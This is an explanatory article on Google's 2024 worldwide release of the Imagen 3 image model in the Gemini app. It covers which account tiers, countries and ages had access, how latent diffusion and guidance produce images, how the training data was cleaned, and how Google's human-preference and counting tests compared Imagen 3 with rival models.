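# Google's 2024 worldwide rollout of Imagen 3 image generation in Gemini

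## What Google released, when and to whom

Imagen 3 was Google's 2024 text-to-image model, a type of model that makes pictures from written descriptions, called prompts. Google has since retired it. In October 2024, Google made Imagen 3 the image generator for all users of the Gemini app, its consumer chatbot, including those who didn't pay. Google let only paying subscribers make images of people, as a precaution after a scandal about an earlier version that February.

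A prompt could be a few words or a whole paragraph. Google's August 2024 blog post, *New in Gemini*, included sample pictures made from requests for a ball gown of paper napkins and for a tiny dragon hatching in a meadow. Google's help page, *Generate images with Gemini Apps*, advised users to begin with a word like "draw" or "create", name a style such as charcoal or watercolour, and then describe the subject, what it was doing and where. Anyone unhappy with a picture could get a new one by typing the change they wanted. Users could also ask for a story or a social media post with images in it.

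Google's researchers described the first Imagen in a May 2022 paper. Imagen 2, which could render text and logos, followed in December 2023. Google developed the Gemini app separately. It launched the app in 2023 as Bard, and the app runs on language models also called Gemini, as SiliconANGLE's *Google updates Gemini with new image generation model, custom Gem chatbots* (2024) explained. According to Google's *Release updates* (2024), a running list of changes to the app, Bard users could make images from 1 February 2024, with English prompts only. A week later Google renamed Bard to Gemini and began selling Gemini Advanced, the paid consumer tier. On 21 February it began selling two plans for organisations, Gemini Business and Gemini Enterprise.

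Google's chatbot could already generate images on request when Imagen 3 appeared. The 2024 rollout changed which model made the images and how many people could use the feature.

### From Google I/O to the worldwide release

Google announced Imagen 3 on 14 May 2024 at I/O, its annual developer conference. In *Introducing VideoFX, plus new features for ImageFX and MusicFX*, Iljic and Yim (2024) invited people to join a waitlist to try the model in ImageFX, Google Labs' experimental image-generation website.

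Businesses got access before most of the public. Google made Imagen 3 available to them in June through Vertex AI, its cloud platform for building with AI models, according to ETCentric's *Google DeepMind Releases Imagen 3 for Free to U.S. Users* (2024). Developers there use models through an API, which lets their own software send a prompt and receive an image. A second route for developers, the Gemini API, opened in February 2025. Solovyev (2025), in *Imagen 3 arrives in the Gemini API*, gave the price as $0.03 per image.

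In mid-August 2024 Google quietly opened ImageFX with Imagen 3 to users in the United States. 9to5Google credited VentureBeat with spotting the launch, which coincided with a research paper on the model. ImageFX was part of the AI Test Kitchen, Google's collection of public experiments, and offered more control than a chat window. PetaPixel's *Google Releases Powerful AI Image Generator You Can Use for Free* (2024) described how users could select part of a finished picture and type in a change to that part alone. Google also put Imagen 3 into Pixel Studio, an app on its new Pixel 9 phones.

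Google announced Imagen 3 for the Gemini app in a blog post on 28 August 2024. It said the model would be available "in the coming days", in all languages, to free users and to Gemini Advanced, Business and Enterprise customers. Paying customers would also get early access to generating images of people, starting in English.

Google had said the Gemini rollout would begin within days, but it took six weeks. ImageFX expanded faster. On 11 September, Notebookcheck's *Google opens AI Test Kitchen & Imagen 3 to most users* reported that people in well over 100 countries could now use it. On 9 October, Google posted on X that image generation with Imagen 3 was "now available to all Gemini users around the world" and added an entry headed "Introducing Imagen 3" to its release notes.

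Android Authority's *Everyone everywhere can now enjoy Imagen 3 in Gemini apps* (2024) took the post to mean that the rollout was complete for free and paid users in every country with access to Gemini. Windows Central added that Gemini would now use the model by default on phones and computers. BGR's *Imagen 3 Image Generation Model Is Now Available All Gemini Users* (2024) reports a test on a free account, in which the app displayed a message naming Imagen 3 while it worked. iPhone owners had to use the general Google app until Google launched a separate Gemini app for the iPhone on 14 November.

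### Who had Imagen 3 before October

News reports of the October announcement disagreed about who had been using the model until then. Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini can finally make images again* said that only Gemini Advanced subscribers on the web had been using it. Mezha.Media (2024) named subscribers to Gemini Advanced or to Gemini for Workspace, the version for organisations. PetaPixel's *Google's Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024) said it had been exclusive to the AI Test Kitchen. None of these accounts fits Google's August promise to reach every tier within days.

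The first entry for Imagen 3 in Google's release notes is dated 9 October and introduces the model to all users at once. Google used the same notes to advertise other subscriber perks in the preceding weeks, such as custom chatbots on 28 August and code uploads on 30 September. The lack of an earlier entry for Imagen 3 is therefore weak evidence against a long period of exclusive access.

In early September, TestingCatalog (2024), a site that tracks unreleased and new software features, wrote that a growing number of users said they had Imagen 3 in Gemini, including people with free accounts and people in the European Union. Its own post of 4 September said that the model had arrived "only on my free account for now". At least one person therefore had Imagen 3 on a free account, and not yet on any other, five weeks before the date Tom's Guide gave for the end of a subscribers-only period.

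The Tom's Guide account probably draws on information from August. Android Authority's *Everyone can now try Google's most advanced image generator* (2024), published on the same day as Google's blog post, described Imagen 3 in Gemini as available until then only to Gemini Advanced subscribers in the United States, in English. That would make the Tom's Guide account roughly true of the weeks before 28 August but out of date by October.

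Google most likely began with American subscribers, spread the model unevenly across free and paid accounts through September, and finished on 9 October. TestingCatalog relied on scattered user reports, so the number of free users who had the model early is unknown, though it may have been a small share. Android Authority's *I tested Google’s fancy image generator and quickly found its limits* (2024), published on 6 November, still dates the model's arrival for free users to October.

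### What each kind of account received

The Workspace part of Mezha.Media's account has a different problem, which is timing. Workspace is Google's office software for organisations, including Gmail, Docs and Drive, and Gemini Business and Enterprise were add-ons to it. Google listed Imagen 3 for Workspace customers on 21 October, twelve days after the announcement to "all Gemini users". The table shows availability on 9 October and gives the later date where it applies.

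| Account | Cost | Imagen 3 in the Gemini app | Images of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Nothing | Yes | No |
| Gemini Advanced | $19.99 a month after a one-month trial | Yes | Yes, starting in English |
| Gemini Business and Enterprise | Paid add-on to Workspace | Promised in August; in the release notes from 21 October | Promised in August; in the release notes from 21 October, starting in English |

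Some Business and Enterprise customers may have had the model before the date in the last row. When BGR covered the October announcement, it listed both plans among those that already allowed images of people, though it may have been following Google's August post. The dates in the release notes also seem to mark when Google considered the model generally available, since some free users had it weeks before the entry for free users.

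In October 2024 Google began including the Gemini app in most ordinary Workspace editions, so employers no longer needed an add-on to give staff the chatbot with business data protections. These editions ranged from Business Starter to the version for nonprofits, and administrators could control access (Google, 2024). Staff on these editions got Imagen 3 on 21 October but could not make images of people unless their employer bought the add-on. Private users had to buy Gemini Advanced to do so.

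Gemini refused free users' requests for pictures of people and invited them to subscribe. Subscribers could generate images of people, but Google barred photorealistic images of identifiable individuals and any depiction of minors. The subscription also included a more capable language model and, according to Windows Central, two terabytes of storage. The restriction on free accounts lasted into 2025. In February of that year, Li reported in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* that some free accounts set to US English had begun to produce images of people.

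### Countries, languages and ages

An earlier version of Google's help page restricted image generation to English prompts and to "most countries, except in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland, and the UK". In its release notes for 9 October, Google announced that the feature was expanding to more countries and languages but did not name them. Mezha.Media, a Ukrainian outlet, confirmed that Ukraine was among the countries.

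"All Gemini users around the world" was still an overstatement in two respects, the better supported of which concerns age. Google had been opening the Gemini app to teenagers since 2023 and extended it to more of them on 1 August 2024, but image generation remained closed to anyone under 18, according to both the earlier help page and a copy from late 2024.

The other exception is France. In the late-2024 copy of *Generate images with Gemini Apps*, Google described the feature as available in most countries "except France and French territories", and gave no reason. The evidence is a single copy of one help page, and it seems to conflict with Android Authority's statement that everyone in a country with Gemini would be using Imagen 3. The help page deserves more weight, though, because it is Google's own wording on a detail that a post on X would naturally omit. The 2026 version of the page,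 *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps*, no longer lists any excluded country, but it keeps the age rule for personal accounts.

In August, Google had promised image generation in "all languages." In practice, it was available in the languages and countries each Gemini app supported, and users could at first generate images of people only in English.

### Image format and quotas

In the Gemini app, Imagen 3 produced only square pictures, for free and paying users alike. Tom's Guide contrasted this with ChatGPT, where OpenAI's DALL-E 3 could make images of other shapes. The restriction came from the app rather than the model, since developers using Imagen 3 through the Gemini API could choose an image's proportions. Google's help page mentioned two smaller limits: users had to download pictures one at a time to get full-size files, and they could not generate images inside a Gem, a customised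 version of the chatbot.

Windows Central, Tom's Guide and ITdaily each named only one restriction that separated free accounts from paid ones, on images of people, though their wording suggested further limits. Windows Central called the tool's capabilities "fairly limited" for free users, Tom's Guide wrote of limitations "especially for free Gemini users", and ITdaily said that free users could not enjoy all the features. The help page for late 2024 listed no daily or monthly allowance.

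Google first published daily image limits for Gemini in 2025. Li, in *Google details Gemini’s daily prompt and image gen/edit usage limits*, reported 100 images a day for free accounts and 1,000 for subscribers. Before that, Google's documentation used phrases like "limited access" without giving amounts, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Publishes Exact Gemini Usage Limits Across All Tiers*. The 2025 figures cover both generating and editing images and apply to a later version of the service, so they don't show how many images a free user could generate in October 2024. Google may well have capped free use at launch, but it did not publish a limit then.

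## How Imagen 3 turned a prompt into an image

Imagen 3 used latent diffusion. It started from random noise in a compressed representation of a picture, removed the noise step by step while following the prompt, and then decoded the result into pixels. The technical report *Imagen 3* (Imagen 3 Team, Google, 2024) named the method but gave almost none of its settings. The equations for latent diffusion come from earlier papers, and Imagen 3 may not have followed them exactly.

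### From the chat box to the image model

Google's August 2024 announcement included a request for an image of a tiny dragon hatching in a meadow. Users typed such requests into the same box as any other message, so Gemini's language model processed them first. *An overview of the Gemini app*, by Manyika and Hsiao, describes how the app handled prompts in general as of July 2024. The language model drafted several versions of a response, using outside sources such as Google Search. The app then ran a safety check on each draft, ranked those that passed and displayed the best.

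The two Google executives warned that Gemini could introduce errors when it wrote a query to an outside tool. They did not describe how Gemini passed a request to an image model, but image requests were probably open to the same problem. If Gemini misinterpreted what a user wanted, Imagen 3 could follow its prompt perfectly and still draw the wrong thing.

Gemini almost certainly sent text to Imagen 3. Google's model card, a short summary of how it built and tested Imagen 3, lists text as the only input. When a user asked for a green dragon instead of a red one, Gemini probably wrote a new prompt that combined the original request with the change, and Imagen 3 made a new picture from scratch. Google also had a way to edit existing pictures, since ImageFX users could change a selected part of one, but it did not say that the Gemini app used it.

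Gemini returned one picture for each prompt, whereas ImageFX made four at a time, according to TechRadar's *What is Imagen 3*.

### Rewriting the prompt

For developers using Vertex AI, a language model could rewrite a prompt before Imagen 3 received it. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* says this is meant to add detail and produce better pictures. In its example, an 18-word prompt asks for an oil painting of a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat, in the style of Van Gogh. The request was for two images, and the rewriter wrote a different prompt for each.

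The first rewrite is about 130 words long. It turned "formal clothes" into a tailored tuxedo with a white shirt and bow tie, and added swirling brushstrokes, a background of blue, yellow and green, and a dramatic shadow. The second put the raccoon in a black jacket and specified thick strokes of paint. The rewriter filled in details that the user had left open, and did so differently each time. Some of the variety between pictures therefore came from the language model, not the image model.

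Developers could switch the rewriter off, though Google Cloud warned that this might reduce the quality of the image and how closely it matched the prompt. The API returned the rewritten prompt only when the original had fewer than 30 words.

It is unclear whether any of this applied to the Gemini app in October 2024. Google Cloud's page covers only Vertex AI, and the only Imagen 3 version it lists with the rewriter on by default is 002, which Google released in December 2024. Gemini was already a language model sending prompts to an image model, so it could easily have expanded users' prompts in the same way, but Google did not document that it did.

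### Why the model worked on a compressed picture

In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues proposed latent diffusion to reduce the computation needed to make pictures. Earlier diffusion models removed noise directly from the pixels, which meant running a large neural network over the whole picture between 25 and 1,000 times. Making 50,000 pictures could take about five days on one A100, a powerful Nvidia chip. Much of that computation was wasted because most of the data in a digital image describes detail that people cannot see.

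Latent diffusion uses two networks, trained in sequence. The first is an autoencoder, made up of an encoder that compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from it. The second is a diffusion model, which works only on latents.

Some arithmetic shows the saving. A colour picture at Imagen 3's default size has 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, with three values each for red, green and blue:

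$$1024 \times 1024 \times 3 = 3{,}145{,}728$$

Suppose that the latent is a grid of 128 × 128 positions with 16 values at each:

$$128 \times 128 \times 16 = 262{,}144$$

The diffusion model then handles one-twelfth as many numbers at every step. Google did not publish the latent size Imagen 3 used, so this example uses the size that Stable Diffusion 3, a competing model from Stability AI, would use for a picture of these dimensions. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) describes that model, which shrinks each side of a picture by a factor of eight and keeps 16 values at each position.

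Stronger compression saves more computation but loses more of the picture. With 4 values per position instead of 16, the latent would be 48 times smaller than the picture. Esser and colleagues found that the 16-value version rebuilt pictures much more faithfully, scoring 1.06 against 2.41 on FID, which measures how much two sets of images differ. The diffusion model cannot restore detail that the autoencoder discards. However, larger latents are harder to predict, so they help most in large models.

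### Adding noise and learning to remove it

A diffusion model learns from pictures that its developers have deliberately spoiled. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the standard recipe. They applied it to pixels, but it works in the same way on a latent:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\; z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\; \epsilon$$

Here $z_0$ is the clean latent, $\epsilon$ is random noise of the same shape, and $t$ is the step number. The quantity $\bar{\alpha}_t$ starts near 1 and falls towards 0 as $t$ rises, so the picture fades while the noise grows.

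Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. Under their settings, the picture and the noise have nearly equal weights at step 250, about 0.72 and 0.69. By step 500 the weights are 0.28 and 0.96. At step 1,000 the picture's weight is below 0.01, so the result is practically all noise.

The network's task is to look at the spoiled latent and predict the noise in it. For a model that also receives a written description, Rombach and colleagues trained it to minimise this loss:

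$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction, $\theta$ is its adjustable weights, and $c$ is the caption after a text encoder has turned it into numbers. The double bars measure the size of the error, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over pictures, captions, step numbers and random noise. Each round of training takes a picture and its caption, picks a step at random, adds the amount of noise for that step, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

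For example, if one number in a latent has a clean value of 0.5 and the noise drawn for it is 1.0, its noisy value at step 500 is 0.28 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 1.0 = 1.10. If the network predicts noise of 0.9, the squared error is (1.0 − 0.9)² = 0.01.

In the same example, subtracting the predicted noise all at once and rescaling gives (1.10 − 0.96 × 0.9) ÷ 0.28, or about 0.84, when the true value is 0.5. An error of 0.1 in the noise becomes an error of 0.34 in the picture, and the same noise error has a larger effect at higher noise levels. The model therefore removes a little noise at a time and makes a new prediction after each step.

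To make a new picture, the model begins with a latent of pure noise and works backwards. The rule that Ho and colleagues used for each step, with the caption added, is:

$$z_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(z_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\right) + \sigma_t\, \eta$$

The part in brackets subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise. The factor in front of the brackets undoes one step of fading, and $\alpha_t$ is the single-step version of $\bar{\alpha}_t$. The last term adds a small amount of new noise, $\eta$, scaled by $\sigma_t$, at every step except the final one. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt can produce a different dragon each time.

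The network uses the prompt at every step. In the design by Rombach and colleagues, the text encoder turns the prompt into a series of vectors, and layers inside the network compare each region of the picture with each vector to determine which parts of the text matter there. This mechanism, called cross-attention, lets "meadow" affect the background more than the dragon. Esser and colleagues let information flow in both directions, so that the representation of the text also changed in response to the picture.

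These formulas are one version of the method among several. Stable Diffusion 3 used a simpler rule for mixing picture and noise, along a straight line from one to the other:

$$z_t = (1-t)\, z_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

with $t$ running from 0 to 1. Esser and colleagues compared 61 variants of the training recipe and found that versions of this rule with extra practice at medium noise levels did best. Their largest model could also work quickly. Cutting its steps from 50 to 5 lowered its score on an automatic test of how well pictures matched their prompts by only 2.7%. Google did not say which rule Imagen 3 followed or how many steps it took.

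### Pushing the picture towards the prompt

A model trained in this way tends to follow its prompt too loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, developed at Google. During training they randomly removed the description from some examples, so that a single network learned to predict noise both with and without one. When making a picture, the model produces both predictions at each step and exaggerates the difference between them. In the form printed in *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025), with this section's symbols, the formula is:

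$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\bigr)$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for an empty prompt, and $s$ is the guidance weight. At $s = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $s = 1$ the model uses its ordinary prediction with the prompt. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that above 1, the model also moves away from what it would have drawn without a prompt. If the prediction for some value is 0.4 without the prompt and 0.6 with it, a weight of 3 gives 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.0.

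Published guidance weights are easy to misread because papers define them differently. In Ho and Salimans's formula, a weight of 0 rather than 1 means no guidance, so a weight of 3 here is a weight of 2 in their paper.

Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improved individual pictures but reduced the variety among them. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) reported in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, the paper on the first Imagen, that high guidance weights improved the match with the prompt but produced garish, unnatural colours. They traced the problem to pixel values outside the range the model had seen in training. Their fix, dynamic thresholding, checked the values at every step, cut off the most extreme ones and scaled the rest back into range.

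The first Imagen depended heavily on guidance, which OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and the Stable Diffusion models also used. Imagen 3 very likely used it too, but the Imagen 3 Team did not mention it.

### Decoding and enlarging

Once the last step has removed the remaining noise, the decoder turns the latent into pixels. In the design by Rombach and colleagues, this takes one pass through the decoder, while the diffusion model needs many. The encoder is not used to make a new picture from text, since there is no original image to compress.

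Imagen 3 produced pictures of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels by default. Google could then enlarge them by a factor of two, four or eight, to 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192 pixels on each side. The Imagen 3 Team showed two examples at 12 megapixels, a fox with her cub and a group of hot air balloons over Cappadocia, both enlarged by a factor of four. The team did not explain how the enlargement worked. An early version of the Gemini app's help page listed no setting for enlarging a picture, so the larger sizes may not have been available in the app.

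Before the app displayed the dragon, Google still had to check the picture against its rules and add an invisible watermark.

### How the first Imagen differed

The first Imagen, from 2022, also used diffusion, but it worked directly on pixels rather than in a latent space. Saharia and colleagues built it from three diffusion models. The first generated a 64 × 64 pixel image, the second enlarged it to 256 × 256, and the third enlarged it to 1024 × 1024. All three took the prompt as input.

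This approach also reduced computation, but in a different way. A 64 × 64 picture has only 12,288 values, 256 times fewer than the final one, so the first model could determine the content of the scene with little computation. The later models added detail but still had to work at full size, so the researchers reduced the computation they needed in several ways. For example, they trained the last model on small crops and removed some of its most demanding layers. They also added noise to the small pictures during training, so that the enlarging models learned to correct flaws instead of copying them.

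The first Imagen needed two enlarging stages to reach 1024 × 1024 pixels. Imagen 3 generated images at that size and could optionally enlarge them further, so descriptions of the first Imagen's three-stage design do not apply to it.

In the 2022 paper, Saharia and colleagues encoded prompts with T5-XXL, a Google language model trained only on text, which they used unchanged. Their most influential finding was that making this text encoder larger improved the pictures more than making the image model larger did. Google did not say what Imagen 3 used to encode its prompts, so it is unknown whether the newer model kept this part of the design.

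### The training data

Google said more about how it prepared Imagen 3's training data than about the model itself. The data consisted of images with text and other annotations, which the Imagen 3 Team said it cleaned in several stages.

Google first removed unsafe, violent and low-quality images from the training data. A model has more difficulty drawing things that were rare in that data, so this reduces harmful output before any filter is applied to finished pictures. Saharia and colleagues had filtered part of the data for the first Imagen, but an outside audit of LAION-400M, one of their public sources, found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. They cited this as a reason not to release the model to the public.

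The next stage removed pictures made by AI, which often contain flaws and biases that a new model would otherwise learn as if they were features of real images. Google did not explain how it recognised these pictures, and it is hard to know how many it missed.

Google then removed duplicates and gave less weight to images that closely resembled one another. If a picture appears in the training data many times, a model can learn to reproduce it. Esser and colleagues removed near-identical images from the data for Stable Diffusion 3 for the same reason, and called the problem "regurgitation".

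In the final stage, Google kept the original text for each image, such as the alt text that websites provide for blind readers, and added captions written by Gemini models. It used several Gemini models with different instructions to make the captions better and more varied. It also filtered out unsafe captions and any that contained personal information.

Machine-written captions help because a typical human caption names the main subject but leaves out the background, the layout and any visible writing. A model trained only on such captions can't learn to connect those details with words. Esser and colleagues measured the difference by training two otherwise identical models, one on original captions alone and the other on an even mix of original and machine-written ones. They then tested how often each model drew what a prompt asked for.

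| Task | Original captions only | Half machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Putting objects in the right position | 6.5% | 18.0% |
| Giving each object the right colour | 11.75% | 24.75% |
| Drawing the right number of objects | 33.4% | 41.6% |
| Drawing two objects together | 41.4% | 52.5% |
| Colouring a single object | 71.5% | 68.1% |
| Drawing a single object | 95.0% | 93.75% |
| Overall | 43.3% | 49.8% |

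In tests by Esser and colleagues, adding captions written by a model improved results on prompts that described relations between things, but made results on the simplest tasks slightly worse. They kept half of the original captions because a captioning model's descriptions leave out anything it can't identify, and an image model trained only on those descriptions might lose the ability to depict what they omit. Google also used both original and model-written captions for Imagen 3, but did not publish the proportions. It did not test Imagen 3 with and without any of its data-cleaning stages either, so the evidence that the model-written captions helped comes from a competitor's model.

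Detailed captions may also explain why the prompt rewriter helps. A model trained on long descriptions is likely to do better with a 130-word prompt than with an 18-word one, because the longer prompt is more like its training data.

### What Google did not publish

The gaps are clearest beside the paper on the first Imagen, which Google never released as a product at the time.

| | First Imagen (2022) | Imagen 3 (2024) |
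|---|---|---|
| Size of the image models | 2 billion, 600 million and 400 million parameters | Not published |
| Network design | U-Net, a common design for image models | Not published |
| Text encoder | T5-XXL, 4.6 billion parameters | Not published |
| Size of the latent | None, worked on pixels | Not published |
| Guidance | Classifier-free, with weights given | Not mentioned |
| Amount of training data | About 860 million image-text pairs | "Large" |
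| Sources of training data | Google's internal datasets and the public LAION dataset | No dataset named |
| Training hardware | 256 TPU-v4 chips for the first stage, 128 for the later ones | TPUv4 and TPUv5, number not given |
| Length of training | 2.5 million steps | Not published |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, and TPUs are Google's own AI chips. Google also said it used JAX software to train Imagen 3. TechRadar wrote that the model had trained on "millions of images", which is plausible but more specific than anything in Google's technical report.

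The undisclosed data sources matter most to outsiders, because without them nobody outside Google could audit Imagen 3's training data or check how well it had been cleaned. Researchers could audit LAION because it was public, and that audit influenced Google's decision about the first Imagen.

The published details may not exactly match what people used in the Gemini app. The Imagen 3 Team tested the highest-quality configuration of the model and cautioned that products built on it might perform differently. Google did not say which configuration the app ran.

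## How well Imagen 3 performed in tests

In Google's 2024 tests, people preferred Imagen 3's pictures overall to those of five other models, and Imagen 3 was especially good at following long prompts. But they found Midjourney v6's pictures more attractive, and Imagen 3 often drew the wrong number of objects. An independent ranking later supported Google's claim of a lead, but only for a version that came out two months after the Gemini rollout. By late 2026, dozens of newer models had overtaken it.

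### How Google ran its study

Google compared Imagen 3 with Imagen 2 and with four models from other companies: OpenAI's DALL·E 3, Midjourney v6, and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3 Large and Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 (SDXL). Raters chose between two pictures shown side by side. Google hid the models' names and shuffled which picture appeared on the left.

Google avoided asking raters for scores from 1 to 5 in these comparisons because different people use the same scale differently, as it explained in its technical report, *Imagen 3*. The newsletter article *Google Imagen 3 Raises the Bar* wrongly reported that raters gave such scores.

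Google had raters compare pictures in three main tests. For overall preference, they read the prompt and chose the picture they would rather get from an image tool, or said they were indifferent. For prompt-image alignment, they chose the picture that better captured the prompt's intent and tried to ignore flaws and differences in style. For visual appeal, they chose the more appealing picture without seeing the prompt.

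The prompts for these questions came from three existing sets. GenAI-Bench has 1,600 prompts from professional designers. DrawBench, which Google introduced in its paper on the first Imagen, has 200, and OpenAI's DALL·E 3 Eval has 170. Google generated its rivals' images through their public services, except for DALL·E 3's images on the two smaller sets, which OpenAI had already released.

Google compared six models in pairs, 15 in all, and collected 2,500 ratings for each pair on each question and prompt set. In total, it collected 366,569 ratings from 3,225 people of 71 nationalities, most often British, American, South African or Polish. Each person gave about 50 of the 2,500 ratings in any comparison they joined, and could join at most a tenth of the comparisons.

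Google published the wording of its questions and the size of its samples, so its tests were better documented than most studies of image models. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, surveyed 37 recent papers and found that many used only automatic measures or described their human tests too poorly for anyone to repeat them.

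### What raters preferred

The table compares Imagen 3 with the highest-scoring rival in each test. Elo scores are computed from many pairwise comparisons, and a larger gap between two models' scores means a higher expected win rate for the higher-scoring one. The last column shows the share of direct comparisons that Imagen 3 won against that rival.

| Question | Prompt set | Imagen 3's Elo score | Best rival's Elo score | Imagen 3's win rate |
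|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | GenAI-Bench | 1,098 | Stable Diffusion 3, 1,047 | 57.8% |
| Overall preference | DrawBench | 1,068 | Stable Diffusion 3, 1,053 | 50.9% |
| Overall preference | DALL·E 3 Eval | 1,079 | Midjourney v6, 1,068 | 50.5% |
| Prompt-image alignment | GenAI-Bench | 1,083 | Stable Diffusion 3, 1,047 | 55.1% |
| Prompt-image alignment | DrawBench | 1,064 | Stable Diffusion 3, 1,047 | 52.6% |
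| Prompt-image alignment | DALL·E 3 Eval | 1,078 | DALL·E 3, 1,077 | 50.2% |
| Visual appeal | GenAI-Bench | 1,095 | Midjourney v6, 1,101 | 48.4% |
| Visual appeal | DrawBench | 1,063 | Midjourney v6, 1,075 | 46.1% |
| Visual appeal | DALL·E 3 Eval | 1,047 | Midjourney v6, 1,095 | 41.9% |

Google concluded that Imagen 3 "clearly leads in overall preference". That is true on GenAI-Bench but doubtful on the other two sets. With 2,500 ratings, chance alone can move a win rate by about two percentage points in either direction, so 50.9% and 50.5% are practically ties. The uncertainty is probably larger than that, because each prompt in the smaller sets received a dozen or more ratings, and a few unusual prompts could affect the result.

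The results therefore depended heavily on the choice of prompts. On OpenAI's set, Imagen 3 was level with DALL·E 3 at following prompts and well behind Midjourney v6 on looks. Imagen 3 did best on GenAI-Bench, which deserves the most weight of the three because it covers far more prompts.

The improvement over Imagen 2 is much more certain. Raters preferred Imagen 3 overall in 69.9% of comparisons on GenAI-Bench, 68.0% on DrawBench and 71.0% on DALL·E 3 Eval.

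### Long prompts, and what an Elo score means

Imagen 3's largest lead was on long prompts. Google prompted each model with detailed captions, averaging 136 words, for 1,000 photographs from a collection called DOCCI. In a pilot, raters had struggled to check pictures against so much text, so Google showed them the original photograph instead. It asked them which generated picture better matched the photograph's content, such as the objects and their positions, ignoring style.

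Imagen 3 scored 1,193 and Midjourney v6, in second place, scored 1,079. The standard Elo formula converts a gap of $D$ points into an expected win rate:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

For a gap of 114 points, $10^{-114/400}$ is about 0.52, so the expected win rate is 1 ÷ 1.52, or about 66%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 400 gives about 91%. In the direct comparisons, Imagen 3 beat Midjourney v6 63% of the time, slightly less than the formula suggests. The same comparison for every opponent, using the scores and win rates in *Imagen 3*, looks like this:

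| Opponent on long prompts | Imagen 3's lead in Elo points | Expected win rate | Observed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney v6 | 114 | 65.8% | 63.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 142 | 69.4% | 70.2% |
| Imagen 2 | 222 | 78.2% | 74.2% |
| DALL·E 3 | 280 | 83.4% | 79.5% |
| SDXL | 400 | 90.9% | 88.3% |

The two rates can differ because an observed rate comes from one pair of models, while a single Elo score has to fit a model's results against all its opponents, so it can't show that the model does unusually well against one of them. Chance and the treatment of ties also contribute. Google's win rates for each pair add up to 100%, so it must have either dropped ties or divided them between the models, but it did not say which. Google also did not publish its exact formula, and a slightly different one could explain why the standard formula gives too high a rate in four of the five rows.

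Imagen 3 was clearly better than every other model tested at reproducing a scene from a long description. The detailed captions in its training data may be part of the reason. However, raters judged how closely a picture matched the original photograph, not the prompt, so a model could follow every word of a caption and still lose because it filled in an unmentioned detail differently.

### Counting and other weak points

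Google tested counting by giving each model prompts from the GeckoNum benchmark that asked for particular numbers of objects. People then counted the objects in each picture instead of comparing pictures side by side. Imagen 3 drew exactly the right number 58.6% of the time, followed by DALL·E 3 (46.0%), Stable Diffusion 3 (45.5%), Midjourney v6 (42.6%), Imagen 2 (38.3%) and SDXL (20.5%).

Accuracy fell with every additional object. Imagen 3 was 51.6 percentage points less accurate when a prompt asked for five objects than when it asked for one, so it drew five objects correctly less than half the time. DALL·E 3 was as accurate as Imagen 3 with one object, and Stable Diffusion 3 was close to Imagen 3 with three and four. Imagen 3 had the highest average accuracy on six of the seven types of prompt, including more complicated ones such as "1 cookie and five bottles".

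Google named several other kinds of prompt that all the models found hard:

- comparisons of size, such as a house the same size as a cat
- phrases that give different properties to different objects, such as a red hat and a black glass book
- actions, such as a person throwing a football
- spatial relations and complex language, which were somewhat easier than the other three

Gemini app users could easily run into these problems. Even a short prompt, such as one for five dragons around a campfire with the smallest one holding a lantern, combines counting, size, action and position.

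Google did not report a test of how well Imagen 3 renders text in images. *Google Imagen 3 Raises the Bar* noted this gap and that companies value this ability. The technical report included an example prompt for a picture of a space shuttle with "STS-1" written below it, but a chosen example can't show how often the model misspelled words.

### What the automatic measures showed

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers also use software to score pictures. Google tried three measures of how well a picture matches its prompt: CLIP, Gecko and VQAScore. CLIP compares numerical representations of the picture and the text, while Gecko uses a model to answer questions about the picture. For VQAScore, Google used its own language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to judge the match.

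Google first checked whether each measure gave the same result as human raters (a win, a loss or a tie) in 30 comparisons between models. Researchers used CLIP widely, but it matched the raters only 43.3% of the time. Gecko matched them 73.3% of the time and VQAScore 80%. When Gecko and VQAScore agreed, which happened about 72% of the time, they matched the raters in 94.4% of cases.

Imagen 3 had the highest VQAScore on all four prompt sets Google tried. On the long DOCCI prompts, it scored 72.9 and Midjourney v6 scored 57.9, which fits what the raters found.

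The measures were less reliable when models were close. On DALL·E 3 Eval, Imagen 3's VQAScore was 69.5 and DALL·E 3's was 52.6, yet people had judged the two models equal at following those prompts. Gecko instead underrated Imagen 3 on the same set, placing it below Midjourney v6 although raters had slightly preferred Imagen 3. A Google language model may also give higher scores to pictures from a model trained on captions by other Gemini models. Google did not test for this, so the human ratings are better evidence.

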